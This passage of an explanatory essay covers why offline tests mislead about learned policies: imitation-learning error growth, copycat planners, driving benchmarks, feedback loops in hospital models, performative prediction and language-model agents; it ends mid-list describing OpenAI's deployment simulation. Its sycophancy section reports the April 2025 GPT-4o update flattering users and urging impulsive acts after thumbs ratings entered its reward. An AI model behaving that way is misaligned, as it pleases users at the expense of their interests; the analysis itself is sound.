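More recent theoretical results are more encouraging for some tasks and less so for others. A 2024 result by Dylan Foster and others covers policies that choose from a fixed set of options, such as chess moves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that, for these policies, the length of the task may not worsen performance if training uses the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action.

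That result depends on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy can do this with a chess move, but it will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly, because the angle is continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which even small mismatches make the live error of any smooth, deterministic policy exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's recordings. This happens even though the effect of any push on the system dies away exponentially quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Their finding applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning.

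The errors grow because the policy reacts to its own deviations. If each reaction makes the deviation 10% larger by the next step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, because deviations would die away by themselves, but it would not imitate the expert. In the proof, the recordings are too limited to show which of two possible versions of the system is the real one, and the expert behaviour that stabilises one does not stabilise the other. Similarly, three models fitted the same logs in the earlier tank example.

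Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system that settles by itself. Random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors didn't build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Plain behaviour cloning did badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions before taking a new observation, improved the results further. This makes sense in such a system, because the policy has fewer chances to react to its own errors.

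Both techniques are already common in robotics. Plain behaviour cloning also provably avoids most of the problem if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. If they aren't and the system is inherently unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

### Copying the last action

A cloned policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking very accurately from the light, even on new recordings. On the road, it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian. Epic's first sepsis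 model used antibiotics in much the same way as the policy used the light.

The car's recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. Suppose a recording has ten readings a second, and the driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, then moves off. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at 299 of the 300 readings, or 99.7% of the time. Its one mistake is to move off one reading late, because it copies the driver's previous action. On the road it copies its own previous action, so once the car stops, it never moves again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

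More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an experiment that compared two driving policies in a realistic video game. The policies were identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
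| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied a lot, but the policy with the worse score on recordings did better on every measure of driving. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, this improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play.

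"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. The right subset is then found by running versions of the policy that use different subsets and comparing how well they perform, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. This method needs far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, but like DAgger, it can't work from the original recordings alone.

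*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a form of this confusion in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policies received a camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped at the next moment, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem.

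Researchers trained driving policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours did best. As the amount of data increased, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed still. All the data came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours added many more ordinary moments but few new situations.

The team reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. The results also depended heavily on chance. Two policies trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting points drove quite differently. One often hit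 other vehicles, and the other often stopped for no good reason.

A better-designed test can expose copying. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) start from one second of recorded driving and give the policy several destinations, which may require it to turn, go straight or change lane. A policy that merely continues the car's earlier motion can't do well on every one. No recording shows what the driver would have done for most of these destinations, so the test has to run in a simulator.

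### A planner that ignored the traffic

Most self-driving research now concerns planners, policies that choose the car's path for the next few seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe time gap from other vehicles, and usually falls to zero if the car causes a collision. Each score is out of 100.

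| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replayed | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (simple car-following rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules plus short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned forecast) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

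PDM-Open, GC-PGP and Urban Driver all imitated the human driver closely, with open-loop scores above 80, but were the three worst at driving. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score, though its only inputs were the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. In one scenario it planned a path close to the human driver's, but its small errors built up once it was in control, and the car left the road. In the same scenario, the IDM rule stayed safely on the road but lost open-loop points because it took a different lane from the human driver.

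Smaller changes had the same effect. When Dauner and colleagues removed the centre line and gave PDM-Open only the car's current motion, it scored 69 in the open-loop test and 51 in closed loop with reacting traffic. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 38, as expected from the copycat problem. Limiting the IDM rule to very gentle acceleration also made it look more human but drive worse.

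A planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and adds a learned forecast of what a human driver would do after that. The simulator steers the car using only the first two seconds, so the two planners drive identically, but the forecast raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

The nuScenes driving dataset has the same weakness. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that planners can match the best open-loop results using only data about the car's own motion, and attributes this partly to an unbalanced dataset. When most of a recording is steady driving, a planner can predict the car's path well without data about the road.

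These closed-loop scores also come from a simulator, so they don't measure safety on real roads. The planners received the exact positions of other road users. Replayed cars don't respond to the car under test and may drive into it, while the reacting cars follow a simple rule that makes them unrealistically passive. PDM-Closed also had an advantage because it chooses between paths using a formula very similar to nuPlan's scoring, and it never has to change lanes. Its closed-loop score of 93 is good evidence that an open-loop score, 42 in its case, can badly underrate a planner, but it is weaker evidence that rule-based planners are safer than learned ones.

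Some evidence from a real road supports combining a cloned network with an optimiser. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024) found in simulation that their cloned network's paths often crossed the edge of the lane. They added an optimiser that adjusts each path to stay in the lane and avoid obstacles, then used the combined planner to drive a six-person shuttle in real traffic. They report that the shuttle drove stably, especially below 15 km/h, and stayed in its lane. This was a low-speed demonstration, and they gave no figures for distance or for how often a person had to step in.

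### Can a better recorded test predict driving?

Closed-loop simulation is slow and expensive, so developers would like an open-loop score that predicts its results. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, tests a four-second planned path against recorded traffic. It scores the path on whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress, rather than on how far the path is from the human driver's.

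In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners that researchers had also tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. For the older measure, the average distance from the human driver's path, the correlation was −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would mean that planners with smaller errors always drove better.

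Both figures are uncertain. The data printed in the paper give −0.14 for the older measure, not −0.36, and seven planners are too few to rule out either a fairly strong relationship or none. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 is about 0.55 to 0.98. The planners also differed in sensors, network size and training data, and a single planner's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

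The individual components of the NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop driving less well than the total did. The progress score had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, while the collision-avoidance score had only 0.45. This doesn't show that collisions matter less than progress, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which left too little variation for a strong correlation.

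One planner, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports speed separately. They also suggest that small faults build up over a route in ways that a four-second test can't detect. A slightly slow car might miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

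Open-loop error may be a better guide when developers compare versions of a single design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the self-driving company Waymo trained models of one design at different sizes. As the computing power used for training (C) increased, open-loop error fell, and so did the number of failures in closed-loop simulation. Failures followed a curve of the form

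failures = a·C^b + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computing power the company used. Waymo concludes that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones. This is compatible with the nuPlan results, because a larger version of a planner probably makes the same kinds of mistake less often, whereas a different planner may make different kinds.

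More data also helps up to a point. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that cloned policies did better in closed-loop tests as the number of training scenes increased, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Like Waymo's study, it measured driving in simulation. A developer could reasonably use open-loop error to decide whether to train a larger version of a planner, but not to choose between two unrelated planners or to decide that either is safe.

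### Robot arms

A robot arm that learns from human demonstrations can also be tested on recordings. Its validation loss measures how far its predicted movements are from a person's in demonstrations it wasn't trained on. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that validation loss was a poor guide to which saved version of a policy would complete the task most often. The study trained policies with six algorithms on five simulated tasks and three real ones, each with several stages.

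A policy can have a lower average error than another and still fail at the task. Suppose two policies each make 200 movements to pick up a cup. One is wrong by 1 millimetre at every step and picks up the cup. The other is perfect except at the moment of gripping, when it places the gripper 50 millimetres too high and misses the cup. Its average error is 0.25 millimetres, a quarter of the successful policy's. The average gives every movement equal weight, although most movements in a task allow some error and a few allow almost none.

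The alternative is to try each policy on the robot, which is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 56% to 94%. A team would need about 290 attempts with each of two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70%.

Some researchers therefore test policies in a learned world model, which is trained on recordings to generate the camera images that should follow from the current images and the robot's next action. The policy responds to the generated images, the model generates the next ones, and so on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team reported testing eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in a video-generating model and comparing the results with more than 1,600 real attempts at five tasks.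 The model correctly predicted which versions would do better.

This is a more direct check than is possible in most hospital studies, because the team could run the same policies on a real robot. It supports using a world model to choose which policies to try next. Predicting how often a policy will succeed is harder, as it was with the simulator that Tang and Wiens fitted to sepsis data. A world model also has to extrapolate when a policy does something rare in the recordings. If nearly all the demonstrations succeeded, the recordings may include few dropped cups, and the model could show a cup rising with the gripper when a real one would have slipped. Real attempts that fail are therefore especially useful for training and checking the model.

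### Stopped school buses

One documented failure on public roads involved a Waymo driverless taxi. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The car had stopped at first, then moved on.

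The school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

These records show that the fault was in the software, that it occurred repeatedly, and that whatever checks Waymo made on its early updates failed to reveal that the problem remained. They don't show why the original tests missed it. Waymo may have had too few recordings of stopped buses, its simulated buses may have behaved differently from real ones, or its tests may not have counted passing a bus as a failure. The records also don't show whether compounding errors or causal confusion were to blame, or how much of the cars' behaviour came from imitating human drivers. Human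 drivers pass stopped school buses too, and finding out whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, not just the number of incidents.

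## How does deployment change the conditions a policy was tested in?

A driving policy's mistake changes the situation the car faces a second later. A hospital prediction model changes its conditions more slowly, by changing which patients staff treat. Their treatment can change the outcomes the model predicts, and developers then use records of those outcomes to check the model and train its successor.

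### A harmful model can look more accurate

Suppose a hospital gives a scarce treatment to everyone with a certain illness. The patients form two equal groups, and a model correctly predicts that 70% of the first group and 40% of the second will survive. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with good prospects, so the second group stops getting it and its survival rate falls to 20%.

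| What the hospital does | Survival, first group | Survival, second group | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone, as before the model | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Stops treating the second group | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Gives the second group an extra treatment | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.55 |

Withdrawing treatment causes ten more deaths in every hundred patients. It also raises the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75, because it widens the gap in outcomes between the group the model ranks higher and the group it ranks lower. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was doing better than in its original tests.

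Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once staff act on its forecasts, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They show that if a treatment helps every group and staff reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the model is self-fulfilling whatever its AUC was on past records. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful.

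In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it keeps the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. The centre now treats the patients who benefit least, yet the model's forecasts look better than before.

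The last row of the table shows the reverse case. Staff respond to the poor forecast by giving the second group an extra treatment, and ten more patients in every hundred live. The AUC falls to 0.55, little better than guessing, so the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The same effect appeared on a smaller scale with the blood-pressure alarms, when treatment made correct alerts look false.

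A change in AUC therefore means nothing until someone knows what the hospital did before and what it does now.

| Earlier practice | New practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat only patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
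| Treat nobody | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

These results assume that patients differ in one recorded yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat them all alike, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Because only one group's care changes, a wider gap means either that the group with good prospects improved or that the other group got worse. Few hospitals meet these assumptions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. Their numerical experiments suggest that moderate treatment effects are enough to cause the problem, and some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

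### Good calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the example, calibration fails in both cases, because the forecast for the second group is still 40% when 20% or 60% of them survive. Researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC, though it also shows the direction of the change, which the AUC doesn't.

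Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after staff start to act on its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, for each group of patients, either the treatment has not changed or the change has made no difference to the outcome. In this setting, good calibration at both times means that the model has not improved anyone's treatment, even though a hospital might see it as the ideal result. The model could still be useful for other things, such as helping a family to plan. The conclusion is less certain in a real hospital, where sicker patients could arrive just as the model improves treatment, leaving the calibration unchanged.

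One remedy is to forecast the outcome under each possible treatment. For the second group, such a model would predict 40% survival with the treatment and 20% without it, so readers would not think the treatment futile. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend this approach but warn that it needs either trial data or records that contain every important confounder. In the example, even perfect records would not be enough, because the hospital had treated everybody and so had no data on survival without the treatment.

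### Retraining on records the model has shaped

When a model's accuracy falls, developers usually retrain it on recent records, which include the effects of the model's own use. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with two hypothetical cases from intensive care.

In one example, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, patients like this one don't get ECMO, and they die. The developers retrain the model, which now predicts 0%. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but later retraining can't detect this because the new records contain no transplant patients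 who received it.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, raise the same worry about decisions to stop life support. If doctors withdraw treatment because they judge it futile, the patient dies, and the death then counts as evidence that treatment is futile in similar cases. They argue this on ethical grounds and do not measure how often it happens.

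In the second case, an alarm predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and staff prevent it with fluids and a steroid, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. As a hypothetical example of what retraining could do, suppose 60% of a group of patients develop low blood pressure if untreated and 15% if treated early, and staff treat whenever the forecast is 40% or more. The first model predicts 60%, staff treat, and 15% of patients develop low blood pressure. The retrained model predicts 15%, staff stop treating, and the rate returns to 60%. Retraining again restarts the cycle. No forecast can be right in this example, because any forecast of 40% or more leads to a rate of 15% and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 60%.

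In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of loop using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. For the main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. To simulate staff using the model in the next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a chosen share of the patients it correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time setting it to flag 90% of deaths.

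| Share of correct alarms that save the patient | AUC after one retraining | Specificity after one retraining | Average specificity over all retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. When just 5% of correct alarms saved a life, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors after one retraining.

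That is a surprisingly large effect for so few changed records, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also allowed for neglect by changing 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as low risk into deaths. Such deaths are hard to predict, so a model that has to flag 90% of all deaths must flag many more survivors to catch them. This would fit the results at higher success rates. When half of the correct alarms saved the patient, ten times as many as before, average specificity fell only a little further, to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but the figures in the table include neglect, and nobody has measured its true rate.

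Giving the model a record of which patients' predictions staff had acted on didn't fully restore its specificity, and neither did leaving those patients out of the training data. Avoiding retraining altogether isn't safe either, because patients and treatments also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

One model's success can also make the records less reliable for training another. In a second simulation, a model that predicted kidney injury prevented some of the deaths that injury would have caused. A new model trained on those records to predict death lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity, although its AUC barely changed. In a third simulation, staff used both models at once, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary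 of the published study, reports a resulting loss of "effective accuracy" of 1% to 28%, with the largest losses when staff acted on three quarters of predictions. This measure does not count an out-of-date prediction as correct, even if it later comes true.

### When retraining settles, and where

The ECMO model settles on a forecast of 0%, while the blood-pressure model never settles. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of the difference. Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with settings θ. Retraining then means choosing

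θ_next = the settings with the lowest average error on cases from D(θ_now)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have lower error once in use.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default rate is always 10% plus half of the forecast. If the bank forecasts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. If it then retrains and forecasts 15%, 17.5% default. Repeated retraining moves the forecast towards 20%, where it matches the default rate and the bank has no reason to change it.

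| Forecast | Defaults when the bank uses it | Error on records made under the 20% forecast | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. A forecast of 0% would halve the number of defaults and have a lower error in use, but its error is higher on the bank's existing records, so a retrospective test would reject it. This error ignores any other reasons the bank may have to charge for risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces are never evidence against it. They also distinguish learning, which fits the model to existing conditions, from steering, which changes those conditions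 so that the forecasts are more accurate. The hospital that withdrew treatment from the second group had steered its patients in this sense, since their deaths made the forecasts more accurate.

Retraining settles in the bank's case because each change in the forecast moves the default rate by only half as much. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, in general, it converges to a single stable model if

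ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast the slope of that function can change. For the bank, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. For the blood-pressure alarm, a tiny change in the forecast can move it across the 40% threshold and switch treatment on or off, so no finite ε exists and the guarantee does not apply.

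If people respond only weakly to forecasts, the stable model is close to the optimal one, because the distance between them is at most a multiple of ε, the strength of the response. If people respond more strongly, the stable model may be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available, and retraining still converges to it when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

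### The Lucas critique

Economists described this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the use of large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Some of these models implied that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. Lucas objected that such relationships depend on the decisions people make as they try to anticipate the future. When the government adopts a new rule, people change what they expect, and the old relationship changes too.

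One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose households spend 90% of any income they regard as permanent and save any temporary gain, and that a third of the past variation in income was permanent. A regression model fitted to past records will estimate that households spend 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%, of each extra pound. If the government now promises everyone a permanent extra £100 a month, the model predicts £30 of extra monthly spending, but households that believe the promise will spend £90. The model may have forecast ordinary months very well. Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

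Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch (2005), who found the effect modest for models of monetary policy, with Lindé (2001), who argued that the usual test can't detect it in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that old estimates remain usable if a policy change is small enough that the public is slow to notice it. This resembles the condition that ε be small. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) treats the critique as a problem of identifying a system under feedback control, like the heated tank, and says that Lucas overstated the case by calling it unsolvable in principle.

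The critique applies to industrial plants mainly through their operators, because equipment such as a boiler can't anticipate a new policy. In hospitals it applies to the staff, for example, when nurses visit patients less often because a machine now runs the pump.

### What live systems have shown

None of the hospital models described above was observed to cause a self-fulfilling prophecy. The cases from van Amsterdam, Balcarcel and their colleagues are hypothetical, Perdomo's results are theorems and simulations, and Vaid and colleagues altered real records by computer. ACP Internist mentions a real failure, in which one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts because their pattern had changed during the first wave of COVID-19. However, the pandemic caused this failure, not the use of the alerts.

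The live evidence from earlier cases is mixed but fairly reassuring. Epic's newer sepsis alerts showed little sign of having altered the outcomes used to judge them. The learning controller in the two chiller plants saved energy even though engineers retrained it on data from its own operation. Those data recorded the settings it had chosen and included some deliberate exploration, advantages that the ECMO model in the invented case lacked.

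The lack of observed harm in hospitals is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals may be unable to measure a model's true effect on care unless they track whether staff acted on each prediction.

### The doctor and the software together

When doctors can reject a recommendation, the dose a patient gets depends on both the software and the doctor. The chance of a particular dose is the chance that the software recommends it and the doctor accepts, plus the chance that the doctor rejects the recommendation and chooses that dose instead.

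In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested how doctors respond to AI treatment recommendations in a simulated intensive-care room. Their team included developers of the AI Clinician. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis while wearing gaze-tracking glasses. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with sudden large underdoses or overdoses.

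| Doctors' response | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |

About 92% of the unsafe recommendations would probably have been stopped, including those where the doctor asked for help. The doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials, so the advice did influence them. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (65% against 25%).

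At these rates, doctors using the software would follow a policy quite different from the software's own. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors would stop about 41 of those, but they would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping the safe ones would protect patients if the doctors' own choices were better, but if the software's were better, patients would lose more than a quarter of the benefit estimated for the software.

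The experiment probably overstates how well doctors catch dangerous advice in ordinary work. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors knew researchers were watching, and the team had designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate. A slightly wrong dose is harder to spot. On the other hand, doctors at the bedside can examine the patient, and they usually set a blood pressure target and leave the exact dose to the nurse.

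Some findings also cast doubt on popular safeguards. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't check the software's explanation or the patient's charts significantly more to find out what was wrong. A researcher playing the nurse then tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. The doctor held firm in 36 of 38 cases, but two junior doctors who had meant to stop the advice let it through.

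Balcarcel and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how often staff follow a model's advice, because low accuracy can be a sign of success when staff usually follow it. That rate may also change over time. Doctors may check the advice less carefully after months of good advice, or ignore it altogether after one bad error. The theory of performative prediction assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A hospital would not meet that assumption if its doctors' trust in the model changed, even if the software stayed the same.

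## Do language-model agents have the same problem?

A language-model agent uses the text a language model produces to take actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, which makes it a control policy, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. Doctors could refuse the software's advice in the intensive-care experiment, but an agent often acts before anyone has checked its decision.

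Language-model agents can fail for several of the same reasons. An agent that misreads a file early in a task may base all its later work on the mistake, just as a small steering error can take a car off the road. Its training reward is only a proxy for what users want. Logs from an older model don't contain the things people will try once a better one exists. A recorded conversation also has the same gap as the drip's log, because the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote and doesn't show how the user would have replied to a different model.

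### Where trial runs are cheap

Confounding and thin data matter less when developers can let the agent act. A developer can copy a software project into a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems, and have the agent attempt the same repair 1,000 times. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way. The developer doesn't have to reweight old records or work out why earlier programmers made their choices. The test is also closed-loop, so compounding errors lower the score.

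Sandbox testing works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running the repaired program. A sandbox can't show whether health advice helped someone sleep better a month later. To learn about effects on people, developers still need logs or live tests.

### Seven users of a health coach

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied off-policy evaluation to the logs of a health-coaching agent. Seven students uploaded data from their phones and talked to the agent over several days. They rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. The agent could answer directly or use a tool to search the web, analyse data or send an email. Ozolcer and Bae reweighted the logged replies to estimate how other rules for using tools would have performed.

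| Estimated reward | Never use a tool | Always use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool success and engagement | 0.328 | 0.229 |
| User satisfaction (standardised) | −0.623 | −0.654 |
| Weighted total | 0.044 | 0.304 |

Always using a tool had the highest total of the four rules, although it scored slightly lower than never using one on both measures above. The total gives tool success more weight for users who know more about health, so the apparent gain depends on weights the researchers chose. The 95% confidence intervals for the two totals also overlap (−0.045 to 0.198 and 0.001 to 0.524).

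The average also hid large differences between users. Always using tools reduced estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, and raised it by 0.5 among those with high literacy but low confidence. But with only seven people split into four groups, either result could reflect one student's tastes.

Ozolcer and Bae warn that their sample of seven people is small and narrow, and that they evaluated single replies rather than whole conversations. They also had to reconstruct the probability of each of the agent's choices from the logs, as hospital researchers do for doctors' choices. Future studies could often avoid this reconstruction, because an agent's software can choose at random between options and record the probabilities. Ozolcer and Bae nevertheless consider their method stable enough to guide changes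 without new user trials, which is optimistic given the small sample.

### An update that users liked

A live test can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that by Sunday 27 April it could see the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

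OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally had good results, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' impressions.

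Unlike a replayed conversation, the A/B test let real users respond to the new model. It missed the model's sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and someone who enjoys being agreed with may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages a bad decision. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the training reward, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because thumbs ratings helped both train and judge the model, the test was poorly suited to detecting replies that pleased users without helping them.

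OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. The company didn't report the size of the A/B test, how much sycophancy increased, or whether anyone was harmed. It did say that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Tests designed around older uses could easily have missed the situations where sycophancy matters most.

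### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has also developed a test based on ordinary conversations, which it called "production evaluations" in December 2025 and now calls deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, along with the conversation before each one. They remove information that identifies the user.
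2. They delete the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
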